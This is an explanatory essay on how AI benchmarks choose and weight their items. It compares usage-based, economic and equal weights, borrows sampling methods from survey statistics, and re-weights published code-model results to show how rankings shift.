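The benchmarks also tested a narrow range of skills. Many tasks involved getting information or working with computers, which the researchers estimate account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, while few involved dealing with other people.

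These comparisons also involve choices about counting. To save money, Wang and colleagues analysed 10,288 of the tasks and stopped sampling from a benchmark once further tasks added few new types of work. The largest benchmark has 28% of all the tasks but only 8% of those they analysed. Their figures for skills multiply the number of workers in each occupation by a rating of the skill's importance, so they don't measure hours. The researchers also compare benchmarks with total pay, which gives a manager who earns three times as much as a carer three times the weight.

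Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, used economic weight to decide what to include. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, which gave 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. They then gave every occupation the same number of tasks, 30 each in the full set of 1,320 and five each in the public set of 220. The published pay figures show how far this is from proportional coverage:

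| Occupation | Total pay (billions) | Share of pay | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and operations managers | $477.16 | 16% | 2.3% |
| Registered nurses | $323.05 | 11% | 2.3% |
| Software developers | $239.18 | 8% | 2.3% |
| Concierges | $1.80 | 0.06% | 2.3% |

If pay determined each occupation's share of the tasks, the full set would have about 210 tasks for general managers and less than one for concierges. Matching pay exactly would require moving about 44% of the weight between occupations. Equal numbers make it easier to report results for each occupation, but five tasks are too few to reveal much about any one of them.

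Economic weight can be measured in several ways. Real estate contributes more to GDP than any of the other eight sectors, at 13.8%, but its five occupations earn about 2% of the total pay across all occupations in the benchmark. Tasks also range in length from 15 minutes to 605 hours. The longest makes up less than 0.1% of the full set by count but about 5% by working time.

Other researchers reject economic value as the main guide. *JobBench* (2026) criticises benchmarks based on economic value for "telling a replacement story" about workers, and starts from surveys of workers instead. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) combines surveys with usage logs to identify six common uses of AI, such as summarising, reviewing work and retrieving information. It could recommend existing benchmarks for only four of the six.

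### The date of the record

Frequencies also go out of date. The Python study used a snapshot of projects from November 10, 2024. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected in 2026, agents wrote an average of 55.3% of the lines that developers saved to their projects. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% in February to more than half in recent months. These developers are early adopters, so the figures don't apply to all of GitHub, but they suggest that both code and requests for help may have changed a good deal since 2024.

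Newer data isn't always better. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found sudden spikes in the later part of WildChat, caused by programs sending huge numbers of templated prompts for jobs such as translation. The paper's main analysis uses conversations from before September 2024, in order to study people rather than programs.

Regular updates keep a reference current, but they make scores harder to compare over time. If loops fall from 90% to 80% of requests, Model A's score falls from 85 to 80 although the model hasn't changed. Designers can prevent confusion by recalculating older models' scores with the new weights and publishing both the old and new scores. This requires no new tests if they kept the results for each concept.

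### When usage depends on capability

A more fundamental objection is that people's use of a tool depends on what it already does well. If a model is bad at exception handling, users may stop asking it for help with it. The usage log then contains few such requests, a benchmark that matches the log gives exception handling little weight, and developers have little reason to fix the problem.

However, a model's failures can make a concept either less common or more common in a log. Suppose users of Model A need help with loops and exceptions equally often. They might ask less often about whatever the model gets wrong, so that requests are proportional to its success rates. Or they might repeat each request until it succeeds, which would take an average of 1.1 attempts for loops and 2.5 for exceptions.

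| Response to failure | Loops / exceptions in the log | Model A's score |
|---|---|---|
| No change in requests | 50 / 50 | 65 |
| Users ask less often | 69 / 31 | 75 |
| Users try again | 31 / 69 | 55 |

Raising the model's accuracy on exceptions from 40% to 80% would add 20 points to the overall score with equal weights, 12 with weights from the log of discouraged users, and 28 with weights from the log of persistent users. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent in about half of all turns, so repeated attempts are probably common. Counting sessions instead of prompts would reduce the effect of repetition, but no way of counting can recover requests that people never made.

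In *A Conceptual Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Search*, Das and Lease (2019) score search results by how closely their mix of categories matches a target, which can be equal shares or real-world shares. In their tests, systems that found more relevant documents tended to match equal shares less closely and the existing mix of documents more closely. They suggest that developers had tuned the systems to the test collections. They also mention that feedback loops can reinforce bias in search, but leave measuring these loops to later work.

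A usage log is the right reference for predicting next month's success rate, because next month's users will probably have the same habits, including the requests they avoid. The objection that the log omits those requests is much stronger against a public benchmark that guides development, where the aim is partly to make models useful for things they can't yet do.

A reference based on human work avoids most of the problem. Patwardhan and colleagues call usage a lagging indicator of AI's effects, because new technologies can take decades to spread. They chose occupations partly to cover areas where few people use AI yet. But human work includes many tasks that nobody would hand to a model. Usage logs and employment data are wrong in different ways, so a concept that is common in human work but rare in the logs is worth investigating. Models may be bad at it, people may prefer to do it themselves,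 or they may not have thought of asking a model.

### From common practice to a standard

Another serious objection is that common practice may be bad practice. David Hume argued that statements about what is the case cannot, on their own, establish what ought to be. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues treat GitHub projects as a reference for the "correct" distribution of concepts, but the share of exception handling in those projects shows only what programmers wrote. If programmers often neglect to handle errors, the share used to train or test a careful programmer should be higher.

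Common practice in writing requests to AI models could clearly be better. Kim and colleagues found that 88% of real requests contained little more than a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the problems in two versions of SWE-bench. When they rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble real requests, the success rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, and MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second. Stating the desired behaviour raised success on bug fixes by 8 points, and explaining the reason for a new feature raised success by up to 7 points, but only 5% of real requests included such information.

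A benchmark meant to predict users' experience should still copy these terse requests, because models will receive them, but a benchmark of what models can do with good instructions should not. Publishing scores from both would show users how much they could gain by writing better requests.

Copying the answers that are common in practice is much harder to defend. Baumann and colleagues found that code written almost entirely by agents introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. That way of working is now very common in their data, but designers should not accept insecure answers because of it. A benchmark can match how often programmers query databases and still mark every query that exposes private data as wrong. Much of the worry about bad practice is therefore about the standard for a correct answer, which designers can set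 independently of the benchmark's weights.

A defender of proportional coverage can supply the missing premise for the weights by stating a purpose. If a benchmark ought to predict how often a model will succeed for certain users this year, then its weights ought to match those users' requests this year. This conclusion depends on that purpose, so someone who wants to know whether a model is safe to put in charge of a payment system can reject the weights without disputing any of the counts.

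### Using several references

Since no single reference suits every purpose, designers can publish scores for several. Suppose that loops make up 90% of the relevant work when measured by finished files, 70% by requests and 60% by developers' time. If Model A scores 90 on loops and 40 on other work, its weighted scores are 85, 75 and 70. Model B scores 80 on both, so its weighted score is always 80, and A scores higher only with the weights from finished files.

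A two-to-one lead does not make B the winner, because the number of references is arbitrary. A designer could reverse the result by adding two more counts of finished code. Readers should use the reference closest to their own situation, or calculate a score from their own frequencies if the designers publish the results for each concept.

A sensitivity check can show when the choice of reference doesn't affect which model scores higher. A leads only when loops have more than 80% of the weight, so B leads if every plausible reference gives them between 50% and 75%. The limit on errors from misplaced weight also applies to the difference between one model's scores under two references. If the references differ on 10% of the weight, A's score changes by at most 5 points.

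Publishing several scores also lets developers advertise whichever is highest. Designers can limit this by naming a main reference before testing any models, explaining whose practice it represents, and giving the date and unit of the count next to the score.

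## Choosing items and weighting scores as separate decisions

The number of items on a concept doesn't have to determine its weight in the total score, so designers can publish several scores from one set of items. The number of items affects how precisely a benchmark measures a concept, while the weight sets how much that concept contributes to the total. Supporters of equal coverage often care most about precision, since they want enough items on rare concepts to find a model's weaknesses. Supporters of proportional coverage want the total to predict success in use, which depends on the weights. One benchmark can often give both groups most of what they want by including enough items on rare concepts and weighting the total by real-world frequency.

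### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, survey researchers divide a population into groups, called strata, and draw a chosen number of cases from each. They weight each stratum's result by its share of the population, regardless of how many cases they drew from it. If a benchmark's strata are concepts, its score is still Σ w_c × a_c, but the designers set w_c directly instead of letting it equal n_c / N.

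When the items on each concept are a random sample of that concept, the variance of the score is

Var(S) = Σ w_c² × a_c × (1 − a_c) / n_c

and its square root is the score's typical error. The item counts appear only in the variance. Adding items on exception handling makes the score more precise but doesn't shift it towards exception handling, provided that the weights stay the same.

Model A, with 90% accuracy on loops and 40% on exception handling, shows how little this can cost. The table gives A's expected score and typical error for a benchmark of 100 items:

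| Items on loops / exceptions | Score with 90/10 weights | Score with 50/50 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 85 ± 3.2 | 65 ± 7.9 |
| 50 / 50 | 85 ± 3.9 | 65 ± 4.1 |

Equal item counts add 0.7 points to the error of the score that predicts ordinary use, but they nearly halve the error of the equally weighted score.

### One thousand items on twenty Python units

The number of items per concept matters more when there are 20 concepts of very different frequency. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, each testing one of the 20 knowledge units that Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues counted in real Python projects, and a model gets half the items right on every unit. The "usage weights" below are the units' published shares in those projects, rescaled to add up to 1. Typical errors are in percentage points.

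| How the designers set the counts | Items on operators | Items on exception handling | Items on closures | Error with usage weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to frequency | 298 | 41 | 0.5 | 1.6 | Not measurable |
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 50 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Proportional to the square root of frequency | 164 | 61 | 7 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Halfway between proportional and equal | 174 | 46 | 25 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

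Proportional counts give the most precise usage-weighted score, but closures get half an item, which in practice means one or none. Equal counts give closures 50 items but multiply the variance of the usage-weighted score by about 3.5, so the 1,000 items estimate that score only as precisely as about 286 proportional ones would. Operators and variables produce about 80% of the variance because they carry 52% of the usage weight but have only 100 of the items.

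The square-root rule recovers nearly all the lost precision and still leaves about seven items on closures. Seven items are enough to detect a complete inability to write closures, since a model that writes them correctly half the time would fail all seven less than 1% of the time. They are too few to measure skill with closures precisely, because the typical error on closures alone is 19 points. The halfway rule reduces that error to 10 points and adds less than a tenth of a point to the error of the usage-weighted score. For these frequencies it looks like the better compromise, unless the designers care mainly about moderately common units such as exception handling.

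These errors assume the same accuracy on every unit. When accuracies differ, the most precise usage-weighted score comes from Neyman allocation, in which the number of items is proportional to

w_c × √( a_c × (1 − a_c) )

For Model A, this means about 85 items on loops and 15 on exceptions instead of 90 and 10, and the typical error falls by less than a tenth of a point. Model B is equally accurate on both concepts, so its best allocation is 90/10. A benchmark for comparing many models can't have the ideal counts for each one, but the loss of precision is usually small.

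### Power allocation in official statistics

Government statisticians have a similar problem when they need good figures for both a whole country and its smallest regions. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, in a Statistics Canada journal, lists the standard solutions. According to the paper, proportional allocation can leave some areas with fewer than two cases, too few to calculate a standard error directly. In the Python example this happens to generators, anonymous functions and closures. One remedy, which Costa, Satorra and Ventura proposed in 2004, is to mix the proportional and equal counts, as in the last row of the table above.

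Another is power allocation, which Michael Bankier published in 1988. The number of cases in stratum c is

n_c = n × X_c^q × CV_c / Σ (X_j^q × CV_j)

where n is the total number of cases, X_c measures the stratum's size, and the sum runs over all strata. CV_c is the coefficient of variation, meaning the standard deviation divided by the average. The designers choose the power q. If X_c is a concept's frequency and CV_c is the same for every concept, a q of 1 gives proportional counts, a q of 0 gives equal counts, and a q of 0.5 gives the square-root rule.

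Blasi and colleagues also raised a group's size to a power, τ, in their language index, but they used the result as a weight, so a τ below 1 gave speakers of small languages extra weight. Designers can set q below 1 without this effect, because q applies to the item counts and they can still weight each language by its number of speakers.

Canada's national health survey combines several of these rules. According to Statistics Canada's *User guide 2009*, the survey had to produce reliable figures for each of about 120 health regions from a sample of nearly 130,000 respondents over two years. The statisticians first set a minimum of 500 respondents per region in the ten provinces, although a few small regions fell short because the sample was limited to one dwelling in 20. This step used 60,350 places. They divided the remaining places among the provinces in proportion to population, then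 split each province's total among its regions in proportion to the square root of population. A benchmark could guarantee every concept a minimum, divide the remaining items among broad subjects in proportion to their frequency, and use the square root of frequency to divide items among the concepts within each subject.

T-Tech also used square roots when choosing items, which made its sample match the real mix of services somewhat less closely. Weighting each template's result by its number of requests would correct most of that mismatch and keep all the added variety.

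Choosing q still involves judging which concepts deserve precise results. Molefe and Clark, in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, describe one way to make that judgement explicit. The designers minimise a weighted sum of the expected squared errors in the regional and national figures, weighting each region's error by its population raised to a power between 0 and 2. Molefe and Clark conclude that when both kinds of figure matter, this allocation does better than proportional or equal counts. A poor choice of power makes some results noisier than necessary, but unlike a poor choice of score weights, it doesn't bias the total.

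### Re-weighting the code study's results

Separate weights can be applied to results that already exist, if the designers published them by concept. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues did so for the 11 units they added to HumanEval and MBPP. The table below averages each model's published pass@1 scores over those units, first equally and then in proportion to the units' shares in real projects. (The study gives the share of generators as 0.05% in one place and 0.14% in another. These figures use 0.14%, but the choice makes little difference.)

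| Model | Equal weights | Usage weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.576 | 0.509 |
| Llama 3 | 0.528 | 0.462 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.498 | 0.336 |
| Granite 3 | 0.447 | 0.284 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.443 | 0.269 |
| Mixtral | 0.178 | 0.039 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.172 | 0.159 |

Every model scores lower with usage weights. Object-oriented programming and exception handling make up 73% of the total weight under usage weighting, compared with 18% under equal weighting, and most models did badly on at least one of them. GPT-4o-mini passed 33% of the object-oriented programming tasks and 20% of the exception handling tasks, so its good results on generators and closures hardly raise its usage-weighted score. It trails Llama 3 by three points with equal weights and by nearly 13 with usage weights.

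Only Mixtral and GPT-3.5-Turbo change places, with Mixtral ahead by 0.6 of a point under equal weights and behind by 12 points under usage weights. Mixtral's score of 0.82 on generators adds more than seven points to its total under equal weights but less than one under usage weights. Mixtral solved none of the object-oriented tasks. If each unit has 40 tasks, the typical error of Mixtral's equally weighted score is about 1.4 points, so its 0.6-point lead could easily be luck, while the 12-point gap is much too large to be.

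The researchers wrote about 40 new tasks per unit, however common the unit was, so the study's averages over those tasks are close to averages that weight every unit equally. A benchmark does better on their Jensen-Shannon distance when its tasks are proportional to real-world frequencies, but their model scores give closures nearly as much weight as object-oriented programming.

Giving each unit a similar number of tasks is a sensible way to find weaknesses. The researchers could have kept those numbers and weighted the results by usage, but the total would have been noisier. If we again assume 40 tasks per unit, GPT-4o-mini's usage-weighted score has a typical error of about 4.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the equally weighted score, because about half the weight falls on the 40 object-oriented tasks.

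The total weight given to the new units matters more than how it is divided among them. Suppose a model's original HumanEval score roughly approximates its accuracy on the nine common units. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.89 and Gemma 3 scored 0.80. When these scores are combined with the usage-weighted results above, Gemma 3 leads only if the 11 added units carry more than about 34% of the total weight. Those units make up 17% of the instances in real projects but 73% of the tasks in the enlarged HumanEval. At 17%, GPT-4o-mini leads by about 0.80 to 0.75, whereas Gemma 3 overtook it in the study.

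### When weights change a ranking

The limit on errors from misplaced weight also shows when a lead is safe. Let d_c be one model's lead over another on concept c, which is negative where the other model is better, and let m be the share of the weight that is on the wrong concepts. The ranking is safe when

overall lead > m × (largest d_c − smallest d_c)

With 90/10 weights, Model A leads Model B by 5 points overall, and its leads on the two concepts differ by 50 points, so the ranking holds as long as less than 10% of the weight is misplaced. A ranking can also survive much larger changes. In the code study's results, going from equal to usage weights moves 55% of the weight, but only one of the 21 pairs of models switches order. Models that are strong on one unit are often strong on others, so most of the score differences between two models favor the same model.

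Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a similar result for difficulty. They place each item on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and treat the benchmark as a distribution over that scale. They measure mismatch with the Wasserstein distance W, the average distance that weight would have to move along the scale to turn the benchmark's distribution into the intended one. If two models' difference in accuracy never changes faster than L points per unit of difficulty, then

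|lead on the benchmark − lead under the intended distribution| ≤ L × W

and the two models can't change places if their lead under the intended distribution is larger than L × W. This limit accounts for how far weight has to move. Replacing a hard item with a slightly harder one hardly matters, whereas concepts on a list have no natural distance between them unless someone supplies one, as clone-robust weights require.

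Sun and colleagues measured how far each of 25 benchmarks was from an even spread of difficulty. The distance was at least 0.10 for ten of them, and 0.148 for HumanEval. If the difference in accuracy between two models changes by no more than 2 points per tenth of the difficulty scale, L is 20. Switching from HumanEval's mix of difficulty to an even one would then change the lead by at most about 3 points. A 3-point change is enough to reverse many of the close results on leaderboards.

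Sun and colleagues also defend the even spread as a default. They prove that it is the only target that preserves a model's average lead across the difficulty scale in the worst case, when nobody knows where that lead occurs. Like equal weights for concepts, though, the even spread depends on how someone has divided up the subject. They estimated difficulty with a statistical model fitted to AI models' results, and stretching the hard end of that scale would change which benchmarks counted as evenly spread, even though the items would stay in the same order.

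Item difficulty is another reason to be careful with concept weights. Two benchmarks can give each Python unit the same weight and still produce different results because one has harder items. Re-weighting the units cannot correct for that difference.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) measures how much the worst choice of task weights can disrupt the overall ranking of models. Zhang and Hardt simulated replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. On average, this shrinks every difference between models on that task by the same factor, so it works like giving the task less weight. They then used an algorithm to search for the combination of replacements across tasks that disrupted the ranking most.

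They compared this disruption with the benchmark's diversity, which is 0 when every task ranks the models identically and 1 when the tasks agree no more than random rankings would. GLUE and SuperGLUE test language understanding, and OpenLLM combines six tasks, including common sense, mathematics and science questions.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that changed order | Largest move by one model, as a share of the whole ranking |
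|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Across all the benchmarks tested this way, including some artificial ones, diversity and the share of reversed pairs had a correlation of 0.96. The models are old, and the table's figures describe extreme cases in which a task could lose 99% or more of its weight. When no task could lose more than half its weight, 13% of OpenLLM's pairs still changed order, and one of its 100 models moved about 45 places.

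Zhang and Hardt call such changes "irrelevant", because random answers don't alter which model is better at a task. They conclude that a benchmark can be diverse or stable but not both. But if the weights change because two users do different work, the rankings should differ too. A diverse benchmark therefore needs a good defence of its weights. When every task ranks the models alike, people who disagree about weights will still choose the same model.

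Some benchmarks try to avoid the problem by counting how often each model beats the others instead of averaging scores. This removes differences of scale between tasks but still weights the tasks equally, because each gets one vote. Zhang and Hardt use Arrow's theorem from voting theory to demonstrate another fault, which is that adding a model can change how the existing models rank against each other. In their example, two models each win 10 of 18 comparisons over nine tasks. After a fourth model is added, they win 16 and 19 of 27, although their results against each other and the third model are the same.

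*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for conditions that avoid such conflicts. One is "single-peaked" structure, in which the models can be placed along a line so that each task's ranking peaks at one point and falls steadily on either side. The paper finds this structure in a version of MMLU.

### Letting readers supply the weights

If designers publish a separate result for each concept, with its item count and typical error, readers can choose their own weights. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues suggest that software maintainers choose models this way. Gemma 3 has the highest average in the table above under both sets of weights, but it passed only 34% of the database tasks, compared with 55% for StarCoder2 and 54% for Llama 3. For a project whose relevant work is half databases and half serialization (converting data into a format for storage or transmission), the weighted scores are 0.68 for StarCoder2,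 0.67 for Llama 3 and 0.61 for Gemma 3.

With 40 tasks per unit, each of those database results has a typical error of nearly 8 points. A reader who searches 11 units and seven models for the best match will also tend to pick results that are high partly by luck. The maintainers could reduce both problems by using the published profile to choose two or three candidates, then testing those on new tasks generated from their own code with the researchers' method.

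Profiles don't need hand-made lists of concepts. Bohacek and colleagues took their concepts from inside a language model. They calculated a model's score on each concept as an average over the benchmark's items, weighted by how strongly each item's text activates that concept. Their web application lets readers explore the results, but someone still has to decide which of the thousands of concepts matter, and few readers will do that themselves.

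Designers who report a profile of scores still have to choose and defend default weights, because a leaderboard has to sort models by a single number and most readers will probably accept the defaults.

Letting people choose their own weights also gives advertisers more options than publishing a few scores would, because any model that is best on at least one concept can rank first if that concept gets enough weight. In the code study, GPT-3.5-Turbo was one of the two worst models under both sets of weights, but it scored highest of the seven on decorators, at 0.71.

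The variance formula and the re-weighting both assume one concept per item, which causes a problem when items mix concepts. Suppose all 100 items in a benchmark need a loop and ten of them also need exception handling. A model handles every loop correctly but fails 60% of the time on exceptions, so it fails six items. A profile that counts each item towards every concept it contains shows 94% on loops and 40% on exceptions. With 50/50 weights, the total is 67 instead of the 70 it would be if loops were scored at 100%.

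Statisticians can separate the two effects by comparing items with and without exceptions, but not if every item contains both concepts. Designers can make this comparison possible by writing some items that test one concept with as little else as possible, and others that combine concepts in different ways. The combined items are necessary because real programs combine concepts, and a model may handle each one well separately but fail when they occur together.

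Weights also can't make up for concepts that a benchmark leaves out. In Bohacek and colleagues' method, a model's score on a concept is undefined if no item activates it. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty that contains no items, even unlimited repeats of the test can't detect the improvement. HumanEval has 164 items, but its largest gap covers 16.5% of the difficulty scale.

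Writing new items can narrow gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing items until their difficulty fell near the middle of a gap, then had experts check the results. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of each benchmark's three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

For concepts, a few items can make a large difference to the total. The ten units missing from HumanEval account for 13% of the usage weight. A model with 90% accuracy on the units HumanEval covers could therefore have a usage-weighted accuracy anywhere from about 78% to 91%. Drawing 25 items from the missing units in proportion to their use would replace that 13-point range with an estimate and add a typical error of at most about 1.3 points to the total.
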